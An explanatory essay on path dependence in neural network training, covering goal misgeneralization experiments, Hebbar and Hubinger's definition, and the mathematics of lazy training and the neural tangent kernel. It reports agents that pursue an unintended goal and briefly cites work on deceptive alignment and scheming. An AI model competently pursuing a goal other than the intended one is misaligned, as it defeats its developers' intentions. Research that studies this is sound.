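# Lazy training, infinite-width limits and the path dependence of neural network training

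## What it means for training to depend on its path

Neural network training is path dependent when the trained network's behaviour depends on details of the training, such as the random initial weights, the order of the data and the settings the engineers chose. This matters mostly for inputs unlike the training data, because two networks can agree on every training example and still disagree elsewhere. Lazy training and infinite-width limits are relevant because theorists can solve them. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its weights barely move, so a formula can give the function it learns. An infinite-width limit is an idealized network with infinitely many units in each layer, and in one well-known version the network trains lazily. It is harder to say how closely these solved cases resemble the networks people use.

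### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. The input passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number N of units in a hidden layer is its width.

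Training needs a data set and a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. It begins from random weights. A typical initialization distribution draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that the engineer picks. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so the same seed always gives the same draw. Gradient descent then repeats a single step many times:

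θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets its size. Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small, which gives gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), a smooth curve through weight space that is much easier to analyse. In practice, engineers usually compute the gradient on small batches of examples in shuffled order, and many add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

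In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that anyone can write down the equations of training and record every weight along the way. They argue that the outcome is still hard to predict because a huge number of weights interact nonlinearly, and the training data is something nobody knows how to describe simply.

### Why fitting the data leaves behaviour open

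A network interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. Many functions can do this, and they may differ greatly on other inputs.

In the standard illustration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earned identical rewards. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still dodging competently. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended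 goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

Even "reach the end" is only one interpretation of what the agents learned. "Head for the tall wall" would also fit the training levels, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over it.

Better data help a good deal. Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to pursue it anywhere. When the data do not separate two goals, though, something else must determine which one the agent learns. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 explainer on the theory of wide networks, attributes the choice in the coin example purely to the network's "prior", a built-in leaning towards some functions over others that is more commonly called inductive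 bias. The word "prior" is not neutral, however, because it suggests a fixed ranking of functions that one could consult before training starts, and a believer in path dependence would dispute that such a ranking exists.

### Hebbar and Hubinger's definition

The usual reference for path dependence in AI safety is Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), which uses the term to mean how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of the training procedure and on the dynamics of training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can significantly alter how the final model generalizes. Predicting the result then requires thinking through the order in which the network acquires its features, since a feature that appears early can remove the need for another that would have done the same job. When path dependence is low, different training paths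 lead to similar results, so one can reason from priors without tracing the training history. The distinction mattered to Hebbar and Hubinger because arguments about AI risk differ between the two cases. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), for instance, treats them separately. Hebbar and Hubinger mostly leave open which case holds in practice.

Hebbar and Hubinger's definition covers eight properties, from the survival of early circuits to whether the finished model can be predicted from a half-trained one. They concede that these could vary separately, but group them because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, declined to assume the correlation and objected that grouping the properties causes confusion. That seems right, at least for reasoning about theory, where a result may be relevant to one property but not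 another. Readers of the essay raised a related doubt, that some training processes may depend heavily on their path and others hardly at all.

Four of the eight properties matter most for lazy training and infinite width.

- **Variance across runs:** how much the final models differ when someone repeats the training with new random seeds.
- **Sensitivity to small changes in the setup:** Hebbar and Hubinger imagine two laboratories that train language models with broadly the same architecture but different implementation details.
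- **Sensitivity to early interventions:** whether, say, a few special examples injected early on still show in the final model.
- **A closed form for the inductive bias:** whether one can tell which of two candidate networks training would favour just by inspecting them, for example by counting the parts in their circuits. The alternative is a rule for what forms in the first tenth of training, then another rule for the next tenth that depends on what has already formed, and so on to the end.

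### Seed, order and recipe

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small perturbations of the initial weights change the trained network, offers a way to sort the influences on training. It treats training as a map applied repeatedly to the initial weights θ₀, and uses ξ for all the randomness during training, including batch sampling, random alterations of the training images and nondeterminism in the hardware. For a given data set, the outcome therefore depends on θ₀, ξ and the engineer's settings. If ξ and the settings are fixed, it depends only on θ₀.

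Dependence on the seed is how much the learned function varies across runs that differ only in their initial weights. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The rule that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the rule that its parentheses are properly nested fitted the training strings equally well. On strings where the rules disagreed, changing only the initial weights often changed a model's score by ten percentage points or more.

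Dependence on the order of training is how much the learned function changes with the sequence of data, or with a temporary change early in the run. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) showed that image classifiers that saw only blurred pictures for roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the data stayed markedly less accurate, even after 160 further passes with sharp ones.

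Dependence on the recipe is how much the function changes with fixed settings such as the initialization scale, the learning rate, the optimizer (the exact update rule) and weight decay. It corresponds to sensitivity to small changes in the setup, although experiments often make larger ones. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of different overall size, using plain gradient descent on batches with a low learning rate. All of them fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but their test accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more generally that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution training finds as well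 as how fast it gets there.

A closed form lets someone calculate the outcome without replaying the run. Whether one exists is a separate question from the three kinds of dependence, since its inputs may well include the seed or the recipe. Changing what the data contain is also separate from path dependence. The 2% of levels with a misplaced coin gave the agents new information, and any sensible learner should respond to that, however little its training depends on its path.

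Experimenters often conflate the effects of initial weights and data order, because the "seed" in a typical program controls several random choices at once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then tested them with a green line and a yellow gem. Many went to the line and others to the gem, with their ability to navigate mostly intact. But the seed fixed the training mazes as well as the initial weights, so the weights alone may not explain the difference. The effects of initial weights and data order can also depend on each other. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took ten language-model-style runs and recombined their initial weights and data orders. How well a run had originally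 done predicted neither how its initial weights would do with other orders nor how its order would do with other initial weights.

### One kind without the others

The coin agents' training data did not determine which goal they should learn, yet Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds. Ambiguous data therefore make dependence on the seed possible but do not guarantee it.

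A single training setting can determine whether results vary from run to run. Among the one-layer Transformers that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, 18 of 30 used a crude shortcut based only on the first symbol when the two rules disagreed, while the rest followed the counting rule. With weight decay, every one-layer model followed the counting rule, whatever its initial weights and data order. Das and colleagues found something similar for the initialization scale. Under a standard well-tuned recipe, with a high learning rate and weight decay, the 26-point spread in accuracy fell to 0.0. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, since two networks can score the same and err on different images.

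The order of training tasks can affect the trained network even when the random seed is fixed. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small digit classifiers from identical weights, trained them on the same tasks in opposite orders, and then gave both members of each pair the same further training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two classifiers behaved similarly enough to meet a criterion fixed in advance, but they still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions. This difference is modest and comes from one small experiment.

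Greater width can also weaken dependence on order. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image networks first on either the real task or randomly labelled pictures, then put them all through the same long second phase. Narrow networks that began with random labels stayed worse at the real task, while the first phase made almost no difference to wide enough networks. The paper also reports that language models of up to a billion parameters remained sensitive to what they were trained on first, but their training data grew with model size, so they had less spare capacity.

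### What a solvable case adds

Experiments like these can test only a sample of cases. Showing that the path does *not* matter is especially hard, because one would have to show that two networks behave alike on practically every input. A model that can be solved with pencil and paper avoids this problem.

Take a caricature of the coin agent with just two weights. It scores each spot in a level by adding c if the coin is there and e if the level ends there, and it heads for the spot with the highest score. Training pushes the score of the rewarded spot towards 1. On the training levels coin and end coincide, so the loss is ½(c + e − 1)². The gradient is the same for both weights, which means that every step moves c and e by the same amount and their difference d = c − e never changes. Training stops when c + e = 1, at

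c = (1 + d)/2 and e = (1 − d)/2,

where d is still the difference between the *initial* weights. Once coin and end come apart, the agent goes for the coin if d is positive and for the end if d is negative.

Each kind of dependence can now be read off:

- **Seed:** if both initial weights come from the same bell curve, the seed decides the goal, with even odds.
- **Order:** shuffling the training levels does nothing, since they all present the same example. A temporary change is another matter. Start with a stretch of levels in which the coin stands away from the end, and c climbs to 1 while e stays at its initial value, e₀. Ordinary levels afterwards bring the weights to c = 1 − e₀/2 and e = e₀/2, so an agent with small initial weights goes for the coin from then on.
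- **Recipe:** the learning rate has no effect on the endpoint, provided the steps are small enough to converge. Weight decay has a large one. It shrinks d at every step, and a long enough run wipes out the influence of the seed and of any early intervention.

If training includes some levels with a misplaced coin throughout, and there is no weight decay, only c = 1 and e = 0 fits every level, and the path no longer matters. The caricature also shows that two of Hebbar and Hubinger's properties need not go together. It has a closed form, since one can compute the odds of every outcome in advance, but its outcomes vary across runs as much as the initialization allows.

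Infinite-width limits extend this sort of calculation to real architectures. Simon and colleagues compare them to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes real gas. In the lazy limit the network becomes linear in its weights, like the caricature, and a kernel formula replaces the two-line solution above. A commenter on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* wrote that this model "simplifies away any path dependence during training". The two-weight agent suggests that this is too strong, because a trained linear model can still depend on its starting point and on data used only briefly in training.

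The caricature leaves out how an agent learns to detect "coin" and "end". It has detectors for both from the start, whereas an agent that sees only pixels has to learn them, and may learn one well before the other.

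## Lazy training: how a network fits data while its weights barely move

The two-weight agent was easy to solve because its output was linear in its weights, so the effect of changing either weight stayed the same throughout training. In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on the weights in other layers, which also change during training. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that these effects stay nearly constant.

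### From weights to outputs

Take a network f(x; θ) at its initial weights θ₀ and move the weights a little. To first order, the output becomes

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is linear only in the weights. As a function of x it can be as complicated as the original, since ∇f(x; θ₀) usually depends on x in a complicated way.

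Any smooth network stays close to its linearization at the beginning of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops.

To see why this helps, take the squared loss L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the target for training input xᵢ. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

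dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

As the weights move, so does the output at every input x, whether or not x is in the training set. By the chain rule, it moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. For the two-weight agent, K is the number of features two spots share. An ordinary training spot, with both coin and end, has K = 2 with itself and K = 1 with a lone coin, so each training step raises the lone coin's score half as much as the training spot's score.

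The equation for df/dt holds exactly for any smooth network at any moment of training. But K depends on the current weights, so in general one has to follow the whole run to know it. A linearized network has constant gradients and therefore a constant K. The equation then no longer involves the weights. It is linear in the outputs and can be solved exactly for the trained function.

Some theorists now define lazy training directly by the kernel. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), for instance, defines training as lazy if the kernel stays constant while the loss falls substantially, and as feature learning if the kernel changes on the same timescale as the loss.

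### A kernel that does not depend on the draw

Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide networks train lazily under a particular scaling of their weights. As Hanin and Nica point out in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the reduction to a fixed kernel involves two statements. The kernel at initialization is nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, and it stays near that value during training. These statements hold for different reasons, and a network can satisfy one without the other.

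A network with a single hidden layer of N units shows both. (Theorists call it a two-layer network, because it has two layers of weights.)

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ(aⱼ · x)

Unit j has input weights aⱼ and one output weight bⱼ. The nonlinearity σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. All weights start as independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. The N terms in the sum then have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of order √N. The factor 1/√N keeps the initial output at a moderate size however wide the network is.

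Working out the gradients and multiplying them gives

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ σ(aⱼ·x) σ(aⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) (1/N) Σⱼ bⱼ² σ′(aⱼ·x) σ′(aⱼ·x′)

where σ′ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The first part comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. Both are averages over N independent units, and by the law of large numbers such averages settle down as N grows, with a random error of order 1/√N. The limit depends only on the distribution of the initial weights, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes, and not on the draw. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved the same thing by induction, letting the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on.

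For ReLU units the limit has a closed form. If x and x′ have length 1 and φ is the angle between them, the formulas that Chizat and colleagues give for the two parts add up to

K(x, x′) = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π

K is 1 between an input and itself. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the formula gives (2.094 + 0.866)/6.283, or about 0.471, so a step that raises the output at x by 0.1 raises the output at an input 60 degrees away by about 0.047. K is 0.159 for inputs at right angles and zero for opposite inputs. Multiplying the network's output by √2, a common choice for ReLU units, doubles every value of K, so the ratios stay the same.

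This formula does not include the targets yᵢ. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) concludes that the limiting kernel therefore cannot relate inputs to their labels. Two images 60 degrees apart influence each other equally strongly whether they show the same animal or different ones. Likewise, a lazy agent learning CoinRun from pixels would have to rely on whatever coin and wall detectors its random initial weights provided.

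The first statement can fail when a network is deep relative to its width. Hanin and Nica calculated how much the kernel of a ReLU network varies between random draws. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025), this variation can far exceed the average in such networks. The formula above is for networks much wider than they are deep.

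### Small changes that add up

The output can change a lot while the kernel, which depends on the same weights, hardly changes, because each weight only needs to move slightly. Suppose the network has one training input x of length 1, its initial output there is 0, and the target is 1. Since K(x, x) is close to 1, the linearized network fits the target by moving its weights by almost exactly ∇f(x). Each output weight bⱼ therefore changes by about σ(aⱼ·x)/√N. At N = 10,000, that is typically a little under 0.01 for an active unit, compared with a starting size of around 1. Input weights move by similarly small amounts, and the weights of the inactive half of the units don't move.

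The output still changes by 1 because these small changes all move it in the same direction. The initial terms had random signs and mostly cancelled, but training gives each change the sign that reduces the error. There are on the order of N changes, each about 1/√N in size and multiplied by the 1/√N in front of the sum, so their total effect on the output is of order one. In this example, each layer contributes about half of the total.

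The weights, treated as a single vector, move a distance of about 1 during training, whatever the network's width N. The vector's initial length grows like √N and is above 300 for N = 10,000 and ten-dimensional inputs.

The linear approximation leaves out the effect of changing both layers at once. For one unit, that effect is the product of two changes of size 1/√N, multiplied again by 1/√N. Summed over N units, it is at most 1/√N, or about 0.01 here. Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same argument by splitting the change in output into three terms, of which only this interaction vanishes as width grows. Karkada's *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) extends the argument to a three-layer linear network, where the curvature term also disappears. The kernel barely changes for a similar reason. Each term in its averages changes by order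 1/√N, so the averages change by at most that order.

The scaling count is only a heuristic argument, and the theorem requires further conditions. Jacot and colleagues assumed a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU because of its kink at zero. They made this assumption for convenience and thought the result would probably hold without it. They also required the total error signal over the run to stay bounded as the width grows. Squared loss over a fixed training time meets this condition because the error only shrinks.

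Classification is harder to handle because its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network's outputs grow, so the weights may never stop changing. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) deals with this by adding a penalty on the weights. For convex losses, it proves that, with high probability, the weights of a wide enough network then stay within a fixed distance of their starting point however long training runs, and that the network follows its linearization.

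Jacot and colleagues also checked the kernel numerically, using ReLU networks of depth four with ten random initializations each at widths 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the kernels had visibly grown at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. The average initial kernel was very similar at both widths, so the extra width mainly reduced how much the kernel varied between initializations and how much it changed during training.

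### Laziness without width

In a wide network, each weight can stay almost still because small changes to many weights add up. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the output by a large number α has the same effect in a network of any size. Every weight then has α times as much influence on the output, so it needs to move only about 1/α as far.

To say when training will be lazy, they compared two things that happen in one small gradient step: the relative fall in the loss, and the relative change in the gradient ∇f. Training is lazy when the loss falls much faster than the gradient changes. For squared loss this leads to the criterion

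κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

Here ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ is how far the outputs must move to fit the targets, ∇²f is the curvature of the network as a function of its weights, and the double bars denote size. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared gradient by α², so κ falls as 1/α.

There is a catch, which is that α also multiplies the initial output. If that isn't zero, the distance to the targets grows along with α and cancels the gain. Chizat and colleagues therefore made the initial output zero, either by subtracting the network's initial function or by giving each unit a twin with the opposite output weight. With this precaution, and with the loss divided by α² to keep the pace of training comparable, they proved that over any fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α. The outputs differ from those of the linearized network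 by an amount of the same order. Apart from smoothness, the theorem assumes nothing about the architecture, and it has no condition on width. (A small κ is sufficient for laziness, but a network with a large κ may turn out lazy as well.)

The smallest example has one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Let the output be α(ab − 1), where the weights a and b both start at 1, and let the target be 1. Fitting the target requires ab = 1 + 1/α. Because a and b start equal and have symmetric gradients, they stay equal, and both end at √(1 + 1/α).

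| α | κ | Final value of each weight | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.049 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 1% |

With α = 100, this network of width one is about as lazy as the two-layer network with 10,000 units.

Large initial weights can have the same effect as a large α. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues trained such a network, with 20 hidden units, on 15 points in the plane whose targets came from a "teacher" network of three units. When the initial weights were small, the units moved a long way and lined up with the teacher's three directions, but when they were large, the units barely moved, even though the training loss fell almost to zero in both cases. In a harder version, with 50 units and 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data rose with the initialization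 scale until it levelled off at exactly the linearized network's error. This may partly explain why the image classifiers of Das and colleagues did worse on new images when they started from larger weights, though accuracy alone cannot show that those networks were lazy.

Simon and colleagues reproduced the planar experiment with 200 units and a factor of α/N in front of the sum. At α = 0.1 the units clustered around the teacher's directions, and at α = 30 they hardly moved. At α = 30 the factor is 0.15, about twice the 1/√N in the wide-network theorem.

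This also explains the role of width. For a two-layer network with a factor s in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues showed that κ is on average at most of order 1/√N + 1/(Ns). If s = 1/√N, both terms shrink as the network widens, so it becomes lazy. If s = 1/N, known as the mean-field scaling, the second term stays constant and the network can still learn features at infinite width. Width makes a network lazy only when the output scale is large enough, and engineers set that scale, knowingly or not, when they choose how to initialize.

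The same architecture, trained on the same data from the same seed, can therefore be lazy or not depending on one multiplier. But multipliers are hard to compare between experiments. Karkada warns that researchers who hold the multiplier fixed while widening a network unintentionally change how lazy it is, and that under the default initialization of most software, rescaled outputs diverge as width grows unless one first subtracts the initial output.

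### Whether a lazy network learns features

Lazy networks are usually said not to learn features. Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning vary, but that all of them at least require the hidden activations for a given input to change from their initial values, and these activations don't change in the lazy limit. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) uses a change in the NTK as its working definition and calls this at least a necessary condition, which a lazy network by definition does not meet.

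St-Arnaud and colleagues think this verdict is too simple. They argue that lazy networks generalize well on many tasks, which would be odd if they extracted no features, and that theorists have missed changes in the layer as a whole by looking at single units. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a sample of text and tracked the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. On average, the vector moved a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any single activation averaged 0.10 and 0.14. They also argue mathematically that the inner product of two inputs' hidden vectors, which reflects how similarly the network represents them, changes during training even when the last hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

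The collective change in a layer is indeed significant, as Jacot and colleagues had already remarked. If N activations each move by about 1/√N, the layer moves by a distance of order one. But the length of the layer's activation vector grows like √N, and Karkada finds that the ratio of the movement to this length vanishes in the lazy limit. Similarly, the inner product changes by order one on a total of order N, and the kernel depends on it only after division by N. St-Arnaud and colleagues also treat the limiting kernel as fixed, and they say that their setting differs from earlier work in keeping the last hidden layer finite while the others become infinitely wide. Their argument therefore does not change the standard account's predictions.

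Their experiment also doesn't fully match the limit, because the largest single change grew as the network widened, when it should have shrunk.

St-Arnaud and colleagues have a stronger case against a well-known demonstration by Yang and Hu, who found that word representations from an infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero on a test of word analogies. They object that this network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so different words began with unrelated random features and kept them. With ReLU units and a second hidden layer, different words do begin with correlated features, but their own formula gives the same correlation, 1/π or about 0.32, for every pair of different words. At the start, "king" is therefore as close to "carburettor" as it is to "queen", and in the lazy limit training changes the representation too little to change this.

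Still, "no features" is a somewhat loose description. In the two-layer example, the activation of each active unit changes in proportion to its output weight. Along that one direction in the space of activations, the change can be as large as the initial value, so it is possible to detect what the hidden layer has learned. This change is how the layer helps fit the target. But a lazy network cannot change its representation enough to alter how a training step on one input affects its outputs on others.

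Small changes can also accumulate across layers instead of across units, and then the features may change. In a residual network, each of L layers adds a correction to a running vector, and designers scale the corrections down so that the total doesn't explode. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes a result of Chizat's for scaling factors between 1/L and 1/√L. As L grows, the movement of each layer's weights shrinks to zero and each layer becomes linear in its own weights, much as in ordinary lazy training. The paper uses the term "locally linearized" instead of "lazy" because the features can still change, which means that small weight movements don't guarantee a fixed kernel.

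## What determines the function a lazy network learns

Once the kernel is fixed, one can calculate the trained function from the kernel, the labels and the function the network computed before training, without simulating the run. Descriptions of the lazy limit often leave out this initial function, through which the random seed affects the trained one.

### The trained function

In a linearized network the gradients at the training inputs never change, so the total weight change is a combination of them, Δθ = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). It raises the output at any input x by Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ). If the network ends up fitting every label, then for each training input xⱼ

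Σᵢ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) cᵢ = yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ)

where f₀ is the function the network computes at its initial weights. With n examples this gives n equations for n unknowns. They have exactly one solution if the n × n matrix G of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is invertible, which Jacot and colleagues proved in the infinite-width limit for distinct inputs of length 1 and nonlinearities that aren't polynomials. Putting the solution back in gives

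f∞(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ + [ f₀(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f₀(xᵢ) ]

Here wᵢ(x) is the influence of training example i on the prediction at x. The kernel alone determines these influences through w(x) = G⁻¹k(x), where k(x) is the vector of values K(x, xᵢ).

The first sum is kernel regression, a standard method much older than the NTK. It predicts a weighted combination of the training labels. The bracket is the initial function at x minus what kernel regression would predict there from the initial outputs on the training inputs. It is zero at every training input, which is why the network fits the data. Elsewhere it is the part of the initial function that training doesn't remove.

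The two-weight agent, whose kernel values were 1 and 2, is a special case with w = ½. The formula gives the coin a final score of ½ + [c₀ − ½(c₀ + e₀)], which simplifies to the (1 + d)/2 found earlier.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that finite-width networks approach this solution as they widen. For squared loss, smooth nonlinearities and a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel, the gap between a network of width N and its linearization stays of order 1/√N throughout training.

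### How much the seed matters

The initial output of a wide network is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Their mean is zero, and their covariance S(x, x′) is the average of f₀(x) f₀(x′) over seeds. The trained function depends linearly on f₀, so it follows a bell curve as well. In the notation above, the result of Lee and colleagues is

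mean: m(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ

covariance: C(x, x′) = S(x, x′) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) S(xᵢ, x′) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x′) S(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢ(x) wⱼ(x′) S(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Setting x′ = x gives the variance over seeds. This variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, which appear only in the mean.

Take the two-layer ReLU network again, this time with the extra factor of √2 in its output, as in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019). For inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the initial covariance is S = [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ]/π. This is 1 for an input with itself and 0.609 at 60 degrees. Let there be one training input, with label 1, and ask for the prediction at a second input 60 degrees away. The influence w is the kernel ratio 0.471, so the mean prediction is 0.471. The variance is

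1 − 2(0.471)(0.609) + 0.471² = 0.648

and the standard deviation is about 0.81. That is large. Around 28% of seeds give a negative output at the second input, although the only label the network ever saw was positive. The same calculation at other angles gives:

| Angle from the training input | Mean prediction | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.48 |
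| 60° | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 180 degrees the kernel is zero, and the network keeps its initial output exactly.

Experiments agree with the formulas. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and variance of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. The spread of the trained functions was already close to the infinite-width prediction at width 50 and looked much the same at width 1,000, so wider networks in this regime still learn different functions from different random seeds.

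### The kernel is deterministic, the network is not

The kernel doesn't depend on the seed, but the trained function does, because the network's initial output is random. That output is a sum of N random terms symmetric around zero, which the lazy scaling divides by √N. Its average over seeds is therefore zero, but its typical size stays around 1 at any width. In the discussion under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a reader asks about the missing initial function and is told that for most common initializations it is zero at infinite width, because it becomes an average of random variables symmetric around zero. That would be right if the sum were divided by N, which would give an output of about 0.01 in size at N = 10,000.

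Other accounts leave out the initial function, by assumption or for brevity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) states the equivalence with kernel regression for a network whose initial output is zero. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe lazy training as equivalent to regression with a deterministic kernel, without mentioning the initial function. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the average prediction of infinitely many trained networks, which kernel regression gives, from any single trained network, which is still a random draw.

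The same distinction limits the idea of a network's "prior". Jacot and colleagues point out that the mean prediction matches Bayesian updating from a Gaussian prior over functions with covariance K. But the network's initial function is actually drawn with covariance S. In the 60-degree example, Bayesian updating with K would give a standard deviation of 1.25, not 0.81. Lee and colleagues show that training only the last layer does match Bayesian updating, because the kernel is then S. When all layers train, the distribution of trained networks generally isn't the posterior of any Bayesian model.

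Freezing layers also changes the mean prediction. In the example, training only the output weights raises it from 0.47 to 0.61 at the second input. So the learned function depends on the training setup as well as the seed, and some settings control how much the seed matters. Multiplying the network's output by 10 without subtracting the initial function leaves the mean prediction at 0.47 but increases the standard deviation to 8.1.

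### Removing the residue

Subtraction and pairing, the two tricks Chizat and colleagues used to make the initial output zero, also remove the residue. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proves that pairing leaves the kernel unchanged if the two copies are multiplied by 1/√2 and −1/√2, because each then contributes half of the original kernel. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) notes that the initial function directly shapes the solution, so choosing it is a way to control what the network learns.

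Averaging many runs also works, but slowly. The mean of 100 networks in the 60-degree example still has a standard deviation of 0.08. Networks scaled to learn features have less of this problem because they need small initial outputs anyway, as Karkada shows.

At finite width, subtracting the initial function leaves a second source of variation, because the kernel differs slightly between seeds. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated the two sources. They isolated kernel noise by subtracting each network's initial function. They isolated the noise in the initial function by starting every network from the same weights, subtracting the shared initial output, and adding the output of a different untrained network to each. In linearized networks fitted to 100 images, the variance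 due to kernel noise fell in proportion to 1/N, as their theory predicts, while the variance due to the initial function remained. A network with zero initial output is therefore nearly deterministic only if it is wide. Strictly, the variance of a finite linearized network is infinite, because rare draws of the initial weights make G nearly singular, but their approximation ignores these draws.

Some practitioners make use of the residue by training an ensemble of networks from different seeds and treating disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This makes sense if the spread grows with distance from the training data, as it does in the table above. Kobayashi and colleagues found that how well the method works depends on the source of the disagreement. Linearized ensembles with only kernel noise, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, were relatively good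 at flagging pictures of house numbers but poor at flagging pictures of scenes.

### Why the order of the data drops out

A wide network has far more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The squared loss of a linearized network is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. But the settings that fit the data form a flat region where the loss is at its minimum, so convexity doesn't determine which of them gradient descent reaches.

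The restriction on how the weights can move determines which function a lazy network learns. Every update is a combination of training gradients, so starting from θ₀ the weights can only reach points of the form θ₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). The n equations above have one solution, so exactly one of these points fits all the data. Of all the weights that fit the data, this point is the nearest to θ₀. Lavie and colleagues give the familiar version for linear regression, in which gradient descent from the origin finds the fit with the smallest weights.

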